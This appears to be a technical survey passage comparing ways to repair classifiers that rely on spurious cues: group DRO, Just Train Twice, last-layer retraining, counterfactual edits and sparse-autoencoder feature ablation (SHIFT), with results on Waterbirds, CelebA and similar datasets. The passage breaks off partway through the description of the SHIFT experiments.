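# Removing spurious cues by editing a model's internal features, compared with group labels, reweighting, counterfactual data and simple probes

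## What is a spurious correlation, and how is a repair scored?

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data without being part of what the answer means. Photographs of waterbirds usually show water, so a classifier separating waterbirds from landbirds can do well by responding to the water, but it then fails on a photograph of a duck in a forest. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites networks that were meant to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens that differed between hospitals.

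The water in this example is the spurious cue, an input property that predicts the label in the training data but the classifier is not meant to use. The bird is the intended signal, the property the classifier is meant to use. Which is which depends on what people want from the classifier, not on the pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the cue, and the networks relied on the bird in much the same way.

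Researchers repair such classifiers in two broad ways. They can change the training, for instance by balancing the data or giving rare examples more weight. They can also find the model's internal features that carry the cue and remove or suppress them, which is called feature-level repair. Comparing the two approaches requires a score that shows how much a classifier relies on the cue, and average accuracy is a poor measure of this.

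### Groups and worst-group accuracy

A group consists of all examples that share one label value and one cue value, so two labels and two cue values make four groups. In a minority group the cue points to the wrong label. Such groups are usually rare in the training data, which is why the cue predicts so well there. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst:

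worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups g of (correct predictions in g ÷ examples in g)

The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are shown against an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds against a forest. The table gives the size of each group, taken from *ExMap* (2024), and the accuracy of an ordinary image network, which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues measured in *Just Train Twice* (2021).

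| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy of a background-only classifier | Accuracy of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 0% | 72.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% | 96.3% |

A classifier that answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water and "landbird" otherwise is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. It is wrong on all of the other 240, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. A second classifier that ignores the background and gets 90% of the birds right in every group has an average accuracy five points lower, so anyone choosing by average accuracy would wrongly choose the first.

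Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), has the same bias. It chooses the model parameters that minimise the average loss over the training examples. The 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of those examples, so a model can misclassify all of them with little effect on the average loss. Unlike the background-only classifier, real networks use both the bird and the background, and they misclassify about a quarter of the images on which the two disagree (last column).

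"Average accuracy" has two meanings on Waterbirds, so averages from different papers are often not comparable. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, which gives the network in the table an average of 97.3%. If every test image is counted once instead, the same network averages 85.9%, and the background-only classifier drops from 95% to 50%.

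ERM's worst-group score also varies between experiments, so a repair that gains ten points over one ERM baseline may gain nothing over another. With the same type of network (a ResNet-50), Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% on Waterbirds when they trained until the network fitted the training set perfectly, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights, and 6.7% when they stopped after one pass through the data. Liu and colleagues, who picked their settings by worst-group accuracy, got 72.6%, and the ERM baseline in *ExMap* reaches 76.8%.

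Computing worst-group accuracy requires a cue label for every example, so a researcher who tunes a method by this score on validation data is using some group information. This information is especially helpful on Waterbirds because the validation set has the same balance as the test set. It contains 599 images in which background and bird disagree, compared with 240 in the much larger training set. Sagawa and colleagues point out that validation data in a typical application would be as skewed as the training data, which would make tuning harder and noisier.

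### The datasets that recur

Waterbirds is a small, artificial dataset in which the background strongly predicts the type of bird. Landbirds appear in 98% of the images with a land background, and waterbirds appear in 85% of those with a water background.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the cue is gender. The training set has 162,770 images, of which only 1,387 show blond men. The counts in *ExMap* show that CelebA is structured differently from Waterbirds, though people often describe it as a larger version. Being a man is strong evidence against blond hair, since 98% of the men are not blond, but being a woman is weak evidence for either label, since 24% of the women are blond. A classifier that called every woman blond and every man not blond would be right 55% of the time. Non-blond women count as a minority group by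 the definition above, even though they are the largest group in the data. The ERM network of Liu and colleagues did much worse on blond men than on any other group, with 47.2% accuracy against 89% or more for the others. The test set has only 180 blond men, so this score is noisy. Sagawa and colleagues give a standard deviation of 3.7 points for ERM from the size of the group alone.

In MultiNLI, a language task, the classifier predicts whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). The cue is a negation word (*nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*) in the second sentence, because the crowdworkers who wrote the contradictions often used one. Three labels and two cue values make six groups. The smallest group, with 1,521 of 206,175 training examples, contains pairs whose second sentence has a negation word but still follows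 from the first. In the results of Liu and colleagues, ERM's accuracy is lowest on neutral pairs with a negation word (67.9%), rather than on the smallest group.

CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The cue is the mention of any of eight demographic identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black and White). Pairing each identity with each label gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. The correlation between cue and label is weaker than in Waterbirds, and it is harder to tell how much of the model's error the cue causes. In the ERM results of Liu and colleagues, accuracy was lower on toxic comments than on non-toxic ones for seven of the eight identities and equal for the eighth. This suggests that the rarity of the toxic label contributes to the errors, as well as the identities. The same researchers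 note that balancing the two labels did about as well as a method that uses full group labels.

Bias in Bios is a collection of short biographies from the web. The label is the person's occupation and the cue is gender, which pronouns and first names reveal. The strength of their correlation depends on the occupations and on which biographies the experimenter selects. If the training set contains only male professors and female nurses, the correlation is perfect.

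### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers called its activations. We can treat this list as a vector *a* with one dimension per number. Properties of the input often correspond roughly to directions. For example, the more water a picture contains, the further the vector might lie along a "water" direction.

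A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on these activations while the network stays fixed. It computes a score *w·a + c*, where the weights *w* and the constant *c* are learned from labelled examples, and predicts yes if the score is above zero. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

Kirichenko and colleagues showed that, within limits, a network can encode the intended signal in usable form even when it does not rely on it. They joined pairs of small pictures, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top as the cue and a harder picture below as the intended signal. When the two halves agreed in every training image, the networks relied on the top half alone, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%. The researchers then trained a logistic regression, in effect a linear probe, on activations from the last convolutional layer,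 using separate data with equal-sized groups. This probe recovered the lower half with high accuracy when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but perfect correlation in training left much less to recover when it was a photograph of a car or a truck.

Probes find a direction for a property that someone has already named and labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without such labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set, often many thousands:

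*a = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + e*

Here *b* is a constant offset vector, called the bias. Each learned unit, or latent, has a fixed direction *dᵢ* and an activation value *fᵢ* that depends on the input. The error term *e* is what the sum does not reproduce. Training pushes *e* towards zero while keeping most of the *fᵢ* at exactly zero for any one input. The hope is that each latent then responds to one thing, such as female pronouns, that a person can recognise by reading the inputs that activate it most.

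Zero-ablation sets a chosen latent's activation to zero and lets the rest of the computation continue. If the error term is kept, the original vector *a* becomes *a − fᵢdᵢ*, where *fᵢ* is the latent's activation and *dᵢ* is its direction. The score of a linear probe that reads this vector with weights *w* then falls by *fᵢ(w·dᵢ)*. If further layers follow, one has to run the model to find the effect.

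Whether ablation removes a cue depends on how well the latents divide up the information. The cue may be spread over many latents, or part of it may be in the error term, which ablating latents doesn't change. A latent may also mix the cue with the intended signal, in which case removing it lowers accuracy. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a related technique, which uses matrix factorisation to split an image network's activations into ten "concept" vectors per class and a remainder. The concepts its method flagged as spurious had an average correlation of 0.39 with the background on Waterbirds and only 0.16 with gender on CelebA. Suppressing the top-ranked concepts still raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA, so removing a direction can help even if it matches the human-named cue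 poorly.

### Strong correlations and perfect ones

The discussion so far has mostly assumed that the training data contain some exceptions to the spurious correlation. Waterbirds has 240 in its training set, and they are evidence that the background is not a reliable cue for the label. A method that identifies these images can give them more weight. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) does this by training to reduce the highest group loss.

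If the correlation is perfect, a classifier that uses the bird and one that uses the background both make no errors on the training set. Reweighting can't separate them, because the groups that would do so have no examples to weight. Choosing between them takes outside information, such as new data, what the network learned before this training began, or a person's judgement about which features are relevant. SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) uses human judgement. A person reads the latents that drive a classifier and ablates the ones they judge irrelevant.

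Kirichenko and colleagues measured the difference on their own versions of Waterbirds, using networks already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when background and bird were unrelated in the training data. Researchers call a classifier trained under that condition an oracle and use it as the upper reference. Worst-group accuracy fell to 73.8% with a 95% correlation and to 38.4% with a perfect one. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, all three networks scored about 94%, so the perfect correlation had evidently not erased the good bird features learned from ImageNet.

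In the same experiment, a network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds scored 75.2% on the worst group of the ordinary test images, hardly better than the network trained with the 95% correlation. Yet it could not have learned the link between background and bird from this training. Some of what looks like reliance on a cue may therefore be trouble with unfamiliar or cluttered pictures, and a low worst-group score alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

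A training set can also contain some kinds of exception to the correlation but not others. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) used coloured digits in which the colour is the cue. They made a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, so a classifier can expect at most about 75% accuracy from the digit's shape. With an 80% correlation and around 3,000 training images in the smallest group, group DRO reached 73.1% accuracy on the worst group and resampling the data reached 72.2%. They then emptied one of the two minority groups and left 3,000 images in the other, so all the remaining exceptions had the same label and the same colour. Group DRO fell to 44.1% and resampling to 16.3%.

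## How do group labels, reweighting and counterfactual data repair a classifier?

Data-side repairs try to give more influence to examples that break the spurious correlation. They differ in how they get those examples. Group DRO and simple balancing rely on group labels, Just Train Twice (JTT) uses a first model's mistakes, deep feature reweighting (DFR) uses a small balanced dataset, and counterfactual augmentation creates new examples by editing old ones.

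A method may need group labels on the training data, to decide how much weight each example gets. It may also need them on the validation data, where researchers compare versions of a model and choose settings such as the length of training. Papers often describe a method as free of group labels when it needs them only for validation.

### Group DRO

Where ERM minimises the average loss over all training examples, group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group currently does worst:

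minimise over θ: the maximum over groups g of L_g(θ)

Here θ is the network's parameters and L_g(θ) is the average loss over the training examples in group g. A group's size no longer matters, so a network can't reach a good score on Waterbirds while misclassifying the 56 waterbirds on land.

Training only on the worst group at each step can be unstable, because the worst group keeps changing. Sagawa and colleagues therefore keep a running weight q_g for each group, and these weights always sum to one. Each training step has three parts:

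1. Pick a group g at random, draw an example from it and compute the loss ℓ.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they again sum to one.
3. Update the network as usual, but multiply the size of the update by q_g.

With a step size of 0.01, a loss of 2 raises a group's weight by about 2% before rescaling, while a loss of 0.1 raises it by 0.1%. Over thousands of steps, groups with high loss come to dominate training. The reweighting adds less than 5% to the running time.

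The group DRO objective doesn't help if the network can memorise the training set. A large network can classify every training image correctly, including those in minority groups, so the loss is close to zero in every group and the solution is near-optimal for both ERM and group DRO. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained networks with both methods until they fitted the training data almost perfectly, and both methods got 41.1% accuracy on the worst group of the test set.

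The remedy is strong regularisation, which keeps the network from fitting the training data perfectly. One form is a penalty on large weights, which Sagawa and colleagues raised to 10,000 times its usual value on Waterbirds. The ERM network then did poorly on the smallest groups, with a worst-group accuracy of 35.7% even on the training data. The group DRO network's worst-group accuracy was 97.5% on the training data and 84.6% on the test data. Stopping group DRO training early worked about as well, with a worst-group test accuracy of 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA.

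Small groups still overfit more than large ones. In the Waterbirds experiment with the strong penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point below for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%. A wider search over settings brought it to 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

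Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Sagawa and colleagues also used group labels on the validation data to choose the penalty, the stopping point and C.

### Simple group balancing

Someone with these labels can also sample every group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues tried this with the same search over penalties and stopping points, and got 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. On MultiNLI it got only 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4% and group DRO's 77.7%. Equal sampling fixes the weights in advance, so it can't adjust when one group is harder to learn than another.

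A cruder version discards training data until all groups are the same size. On Waterbirds, this leaves at most 224 of the 4,795 training images, 56 from each of the four groups. Kirichenko and colleagues cite earlier work by Idrissi and colleagues in which this method's worst-group accuracy was 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA.

More recent results also favour balancing. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) reports 90.0% on Waterbirds from training with balanced groups. Training on a random tenth of the images, also balanced by group, gave 92.7%, slightly more than the 91.4% the paper quotes for group DRO. On a dataset of coloured digits, balanced training reached 81.5%, compared with a quoted 58.7% for group DRO. A feature-level repair that uses training group labels should therefore have to beat balanced training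 as well as ERM.

### Just Train Twice

JTT replaces the training group labels with a guess. A network that trains only briefly, or under strong regularisation, tends to learn the groups in which the cue works and to misclassify many examples from the others. Liu and colleagues turn this into two training runs:

1. Train a network with ERM for T epochs (passes through the data) and collect the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the error set E.
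2. Train a second network on all the data, counting every example in E λ times.

The second run minimises

λ × (sum of losses over E) + (sum of losses over all other examples)

The upweighting factor λ was 100 on Waterbirds, after a first run of 60 epochs, and 50 on CelebA, after a first run of one epoch. The first run has to stop at the right time, because a network trained too long fits nearly everything and leaves the error set almost empty, while stopping too early makes the mistakes less informative about the groups.

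On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). The rates Liu and colleagues report imply that the set held roughly 260 images, more than half of them waterbirds on water. In those images the background matches the label, but waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set, and the first network misclassified many of them.

When Liu and colleagues dropped the extra images of waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. It was only 75.9% when they used the true group labels to upweight just the images in which bird and background disagree. JTT seems to work partly by correcting the imbalance between the two labels, as well as the one between backgrounds. In the second run, waterbirds on land rise from 1.2% of the training data to about 16%, so the result is a rough form of group balancing.

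The particular images in the error set mattered much less than their groups. Replacing each one with a random image from the same group lowered performance by only 0.7 points.

JTT needs no group labels for training data, but it does need them for validation data. Liu and colleagues chose T, λ and the regularisation by worst-group accuracy on a group-labelled validation set. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. JTT tuned by average accuracy therefore had lower worst-group accuracy on both datasets than ERM tuned by worst-group accuracy (72.6% and 47.2%).

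However, the number of labels can be small. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set (119 images), but dropped to 76.0% with a twentieth.

### Retraining only the last layer

DFR starts from an ordinary ERM network and changes only its last layer, which turns the network's final activations into a prediction. Kirichenko and colleagues discard this layer and run the rest of the network on a small dataset with equal-sized groups. They then train a linear probe on the resulting activations by logistic regression and use it as the new last layer.

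DFR takes its balanced data from the validation set, keeping every example of the smallest group and drawing the same number from each of the others. It repeats this with ten random draws and averages the learned weights. A penalty pushes many of the weights to exactly zero, so some features have no effect on the new layer's output. This resembles feature-level repair, except that the balanced data determine which features to drop, without anyone having to interpret them.

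Deep feature reweighting (DFR) raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. It uses no group labels from the training data, but it uses those from the validation data both to train the last layer and to choose the strength of the penalty. Just Train Twice (JTT) uses the same validation labels only to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such labels should use them to improve the model directly, and DFR's six-point lead over JTT on Waterbirds supports this.

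DFR's success fits the earlier results on grey backgrounds. The ERM network had already learned to represent the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues also cite a follow-up study by Izmailov and colleagues (2022), which found that ERM features were highly competitive with those from group DRO. This is also encouraging for feature-level repair, since removing a cue can only help if the network represents the intended signal separately. But a linear method that needs little compute can use that separate representation too.

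Retraining only the last layer can correct a network less than training the whole network. Kirichenko and colleagues applied last-layer retraining to an ImageNet network that relied on texture more than shape. On images in which the two conflict, the original network's prediction matched the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

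The approach can also fail when the network never learned the intended signal. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in small photographs with four artificial cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each cue agreed with the label 95% of the time. All four would be wrong in only about one image in 160,000, so this worst group was practically empty in the training set of 8,000 images. On that group, DFR reached 43.6% accuracy, group DRO 34.4% and JTT 0.2%.

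Alavi then created training images in which all four cues were random. Retraining only the last layer on these images gave 19.0%, while retraining the whole network gave 71.3%. In a similar experiment on bird photographs with a network pretrained on ImageNet, the gap was much smaller (95.7% against 98.2%). DFR's strong results on Waterbirds and CelebA may therefore depend heavily on pretraining.

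### Current results on Waterbirds and CelebA

Recent papers report different results for the same methods, for example *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with Waterbirds first and CelebA second.

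| Method | Group labels on training data | Group labels on validation data | Original paper | Zhao and colleagues | Jo and colleagues | Alavi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | Optional, for settings | – | 75.0 / 67.4 | 62.6 / 47.7 | 74.1 / 44.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | For settings | 91.4 / 88.9 | 86.5 / 88.3 | 90.6 / 89.3 | 86.3 / 87.6 |
| JTT | No | For settings | 86.7 / 81.1 | 86.7 / 81.1 | 83.8 / 81.5 | 80.6 / 49.8 |
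| DFR | No | For the last layer and settings | 92.9 / 88.3 | – | – | 92.2 / 89.9 |

Zhao and colleagues copied their baseline results from earlier papers where they could. In their table, JTT is level with group DRO on Waterbirds and clearly behind it in the other columns. But their Waterbirds figure for group DRO is almost five points below the best result Sagawa and colleagues got, and close to what Sagawa and colleagues got from early stopping alone.

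Alavi ran all the methods with the same type of network and optimiser, and evaluated each one after the last epoch. In this setup, JTT did little better than ERM on CelebA. JTT depends heavily on when training stops, so the fixed stopping point may explain much of why its gain was small.

The ranking of the newest methods depends on the information they use. Among methods that use group labels for the training data, CPT, a 2024 method, has the highest scores in Zhao and colleagues' table, with 93.5% on Waterbirds and 92.0% on CelebA. CPT keeps a vision transformer fixed and learns a few extra input vectors, or prompts, for it.

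Zhao and colleagues' own method, D2CP, reaches 90.8% and 91.8%. They pick the model version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, so D2CP needs the same group labels as JTT, although they list it as using none. Part of the score also comes from their vision transformer, which reaches 67.4% on CelebA with plain training, about 20 points more than a ResNet-50 usually gets.

D2CP combines a data-side repair with the removal of internal features. It first trains an image generator that breaks each picture into separate concepts. It then guesses cue labels from the concepts that most strongly drive a biased classifier, and trains with group DRO on the resulting groups. Meanwhile, a second branch of the network learns to predict the guessed cue. D2CP takes the features that predict the label and removes the directions that this branch uses.

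Adding the second branch and this removal step to the rest of the system raised worst-group accuracy from 86.9% to 90.8% on Waterbirds and from 88.9% to 91.8% on CelebA. In a simpler version without a second set of guessed groups, the same addition raised accuracy from 84.4% to 88.7% on CelebA but lowered it from 85.6% to 83.3% on Waterbirds. Feature removal can apparently add a few points to a repair made through the data, but not reliably.

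Jo and colleagues propose POTER, which gives more weight to training examples whose features lie close to those of reference examples with the same label. It builds the reference set mostly from minority examples in the validation data, which is the only data that needs group labels. Unlike JTT, POTER needs only one training run and doesn't use a model's errors. It reaches 90.9% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA.

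This makes a difference when some training labels are wrong. A mislabelled example has a high loss, just like an example that breaks the correlation, so loss-based methods can't easily separate the two. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels on Waterbirds, group DRO fell from 90.6% to 52.2%, while POTER fell only to 85.3%. On CelebA, group DRO ended at 54.8% and POTER at 78.2%.

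Some methods use no group labels at all. Fazla and Hashemi train one network to exaggerate the bias and a second to learn what the first misses. They use the two networks' losses to select a tenth of the training images, and ordinary training on this subset reaches 91.9% on Waterbirds. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for examples whose features lie closer to another class's average than to their own class's. They treat these examples as the minority, use them to estimate where the class average would lie without the bias, and learn to rescale the features towards that estimate. They report an average gain of about 20 points over ERM across several image and text datasets.

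On Waterbirds, methods from 2025 and 2026 that work from the original images do not clearly outperform DFR, a 2022 method. On CelebA, they score up to about three points higher, partly because they use stronger networks.

### Shortcuts in language-model reasoning

These rankings may not carry over to other tasks. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several of the methods on three artificial reasoning tasks. In one, the model must decide whether a + b is at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether a is at least 5. In the training data, 70% of examples follow the shortcut rule and 30% follow the true rule. The paper measured accuracy on test examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

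JTT scored 19.0% on these examples, no better than ordinary fine-tuning at 19.4%. Group DRO, which used labels for the shortcut, reached 36.0%, but nearly all of its gain came from the addition task, where accuracy rose from 3.2% to 48.0%. It gained less than three points on the other two tasks. Removing the examples on which the model was most confident did better, at 54.6%.

Cao and colleagues' own method, SART, scored 87.9%. It compares the parameter update that each training example would cause with the update that would improve performance on 500 validation examples. SART gives less weight to examples whose updates point in a different direction, and removes part of those updates. All 500 validation examples follow the true rule, so SART uses clean data throughout training. None of the baselines trains directly on those 500 examples, as DFR would, so it is unclear how much of the gain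 comes from the method and how much from the extra information.

The model had only 3.2 million parameters and was trained on only 2,000 examples per task. The result shows that upweighting errors can fail completely, but it is weak evidence about large language models.

### Counterfactual examples written by people

All the methods so far, apart from SART's use of validation data, need real examples that break the correlation. Counterfactual augmentation creates such examples instead. It can change the cue and keep the label, for instance by moving a duck from a lake to a forest, or it can change the intended signal and the label and keep everything else.

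In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked crowdworkers to edit texts such as film reviews to change the label while changing as little else as possible. A worker might turn "a gripping horror film" into "a dull horror film". If horror films mostly have bad reviews in the original data, the word "horror" is a spurious cue. Both the original and the edited review contain "horror", so the classifier can't use it to tell them apart and has to use the words that the worker changed.

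Counterfactual editing doesn't require anyone to list the cues in advance or label the groups, because the editors decide for each text which words determine the label. People make a similar judgement in SHIFT, but once per internal feature rather than once per example.

The weakness of counterfactual data is that editors change only some of the words that matter. If editors swap only adjectives, a phrase like "I left after twenty minutes" appears with both labels, and the classifier learns to ignore it although it is a good sign of a bad review. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2022) found that edited data can keep a model from learning useful features that the editors left unchanged, and can strengthen existing spurious correlations.

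### Edits that cover only some of the cues

Programs can now produce edits far more cheaply than people can, particularly for images. Typically, one program proposes and makes an edit that should change a cue but not the label, and a second program, the validator, checks that the intended signal is intact. Alavi studies what goes wrong when the edits miss some of the cues or the validator accepts bad edits.

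Alavi's analysis begins with a simple linear classifier. Each cue has a strength s, which in one version of the model is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often the cue agrees with the label in training. The intended signal has a strength of the same form. Edits that make a cue random reduce its strength to zero, and Alavi calls such a cue covered. The classifier is right on a group if the following margin is positive:

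margin = strength of the intended signal + strengths of uncovered cues that point to the right label − strengths of uncovered cues that point to the wrong label

Suppose the intended signal agrees with the label 80% of the time, the background 90% and a watermark 85%. Their strengths are 1.39, 2.20 and 1.73. When only the background is misleading, the margin is 1.39 + 1.73 − 2.20 = 0.92, and the classifier is right. If a repair covers the watermark, the margin for the same group falls to 1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81, and the classifier is wrong because the watermark no longer offsets part of the misleading background.

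The margin of the worst group, in which both cues mislead, improves from −2.54 to −0.81. Alavi proves that, in the model, covering another cue never lowers worst-group accuracy but can lower the accuracy of particular groups. Other researchers had already observed this and named it the Whac-a-Mole effect. The analysis also implies that covering every cue isn't always necessary, because the intended signal only has to outweigh the uncovered cues combined.

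Real networks behaved much as the model predicts. Alavi made a version of Waterbirds with two cues, the background and a semi-transparent watermark. ERM scored 66.5% on the worst group. Covering only the background raised this to 93.4%, covering only the watermark raised it to 85.8%, and covering both raised it to 98.2%. But covering one cue lowered accuracy on images where only the other cue was misleading, from 97.3% to 93.5% when the background was covered and from 91.9% to 86.2% when the watermark was covered.

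The damage was larger with more cues. In the experiment with cats and dogs, Alavi added four more cues and covered only the original four. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on images where only uncovered cues were misleading. Feature-level repair presumably carries the same risk, because ablating the features for one cue also removes any counteracting effect that cue had on another.

### Validators that accept bad edits

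A validator wrongly accepts an edit when the edit has changed the intended signal but not the label, such as a picture that now shows a landbird but is still labeled "waterbird". Training on such pictures makes the network rely less on the bird and relatively more on any cue the edits don't cover.

Even a low error rate does harm when coverage is partial. With only the background covered, a false-accept rate of 5% reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. With both cues covered, it was still 85.9% at a rate of 10%. Alavi had predicted that the two networks could tolerate rates of 10% and 50%, which was too optimistic. A corrected formula that accounts for the rarity of waterbirds gives 3% and 21%. It fits the results much better, but Alavi derived it after seeing them.

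Alavi's repair procedure, PEEL, tries to guard against both problems. It applies each candidate edit and measures how much the classifier's output changes, compared with harmless edits such as mirroring the picture. It then audits a sample of each influential type of edit, discards the types that often change the intended signal, retrains the network on the remaining edits and repeats. On the two-cue Waterbirds dataset, one candidate edit deliberately replaced the bird with one of the other class. The audit rejected this edit. Without the audit, worst-group accuracy dropped from 98.2% to 85.6%.

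The next table compares PEEL with the methods that use group labels. UrbanCars is an image dataset with two cues, the background and an object next to the car. "Exact edits" means that PEEL used a hand-made list of edits that change the cue perfectly. "Generated edits" means that PEEL proposed edits based on the model's mistakes and made them with an image generator.

| Method | Two-cue Waterbirds | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
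|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.5 | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 |
| Group DRO | 85.6 | 86.3 | 80.5 | 87.6 |
| JTT | 83.1 | 80.6 | 71.2 | 49.8 |
| DFR | 89.6 | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 |
| PEEL, exact edits | 98.2 | 94.0 | 94.1 | – |
| PEEL, generated edits | 78.9 | 80.0 | 72.0 | 42.8 |

With exact edits, PEEL beats every method that uses group labels, but it also uses much more information than they do. On Waterbirds, an exact edit pastes the same bird onto another background, so whoever supplies it must already know the cue and be able to change it without altering the bird. One variant of PEEL used the model's mistakes to choose from a library of such edits and did almost as well, with 93.5% on Waterbirds, but the library already contained the right edits.

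Few real datasets come with such a tool, so the row for generated edits is a better guide to ordinary use. In that row, PEEL scores lower than DFR on all four datasets and no better than ERM on CelebA. On the harder version of Spawrious, a dataset of dogs against various backgrounds, PEEL scored 46.5%, above DFR at 44.1% and group DRO at 40.2%.

The image editor seems to have been the main obstacle. PEEL identified the background as a cue on Waterbirds and both cues on UrbanCars, and its edits rarely damaged the bird or the car. But only 14% to 43% of the edits the validator accepted changed the background from one type to the other.

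## What did the first test of ablating sparse-autoencoder features show?

Data-side repairs require someone to find or make examples in which the cue and the label disagree. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested a repair without such examples. They trained a classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then inspected the SAE latents that the classifier relied on, and the researchers ablated those that had nothing to do with profession. After they retrained the classifier on the same biased data, its worst-group accuracy was close to that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

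Marks and colleagues give two reasons for studying such an extreme case. In some tasks the examples of each class come from different sources, so there may be no examples where the cue fails to predict the label. They also argue that a spurious cue is a problem because nobody intended the classifier to use it, however well it predicts the label. A repair that works only when the cue sometimes fails doesn't address that problem.

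### The four steps of SHIFT

The method, SHIFT, starts from a classifier built on a language model, the classifier's labelled training data, and SAEs for the model's layers.

1. Estimate how much each latent affects the classifier's loss on the training data, and keep the latents above a threshold.
2. Have a person read each remaining latent and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Zero-ablate the latents judged irrelevant.
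4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

The first step asks what would happen to the loss if a latent were switched off. If m(f) is the loss when the latent has activation f, then

effect of ablation = m(0) − m(f)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. A positive effect means the latent was helping the classifier. Measuring the effect exactly would take a separate run of the model for every latent, and each SAE has many thousands.

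A faster estimate uses the slope of the loss with respect to each latent's activation f, which a single backward pass gives for all latents at once. Multiplying the slope by −f predicts the effect of setting the activation to zero, but only if the slope stays roughly constant between f and zero. Suppose the classifier's score is f, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), and f = 4. Ablation raises the loss by 0.67, but the estimate predicts a rise of only 0.07, because the classifier is already confident at f = 4 and the loss is almost flat there.

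Marks and colleagues therefore use integrated gradients, which averages the slope over ten points between zero and the actual activation:

effect ≈ −f × (average slope of m at 0, 0.1f, 0.2f, …, 0.9f)

In the example, this gives 0.77, much closer to the true value. They sum each latent's effects over all the words of a biography, then average the totals over biographies.

For the second step they used Neuronpedia, a website that shows which texts activate a latent most and which words the latent makes the model more likely to produce. One latent responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née", so they ablated it. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse".

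### Professors and nurses

Marks and colleagues ran the experiment on two language models, Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) and Google's Gemma-2-2B (about two billion). They averaged the model's activations over all the words of a biography and trained a linear classifier, or head, on the result. They kept the language model fixed throughout, so the classifier is a linear probe in the sense used above, and step 4 retrains only the head.

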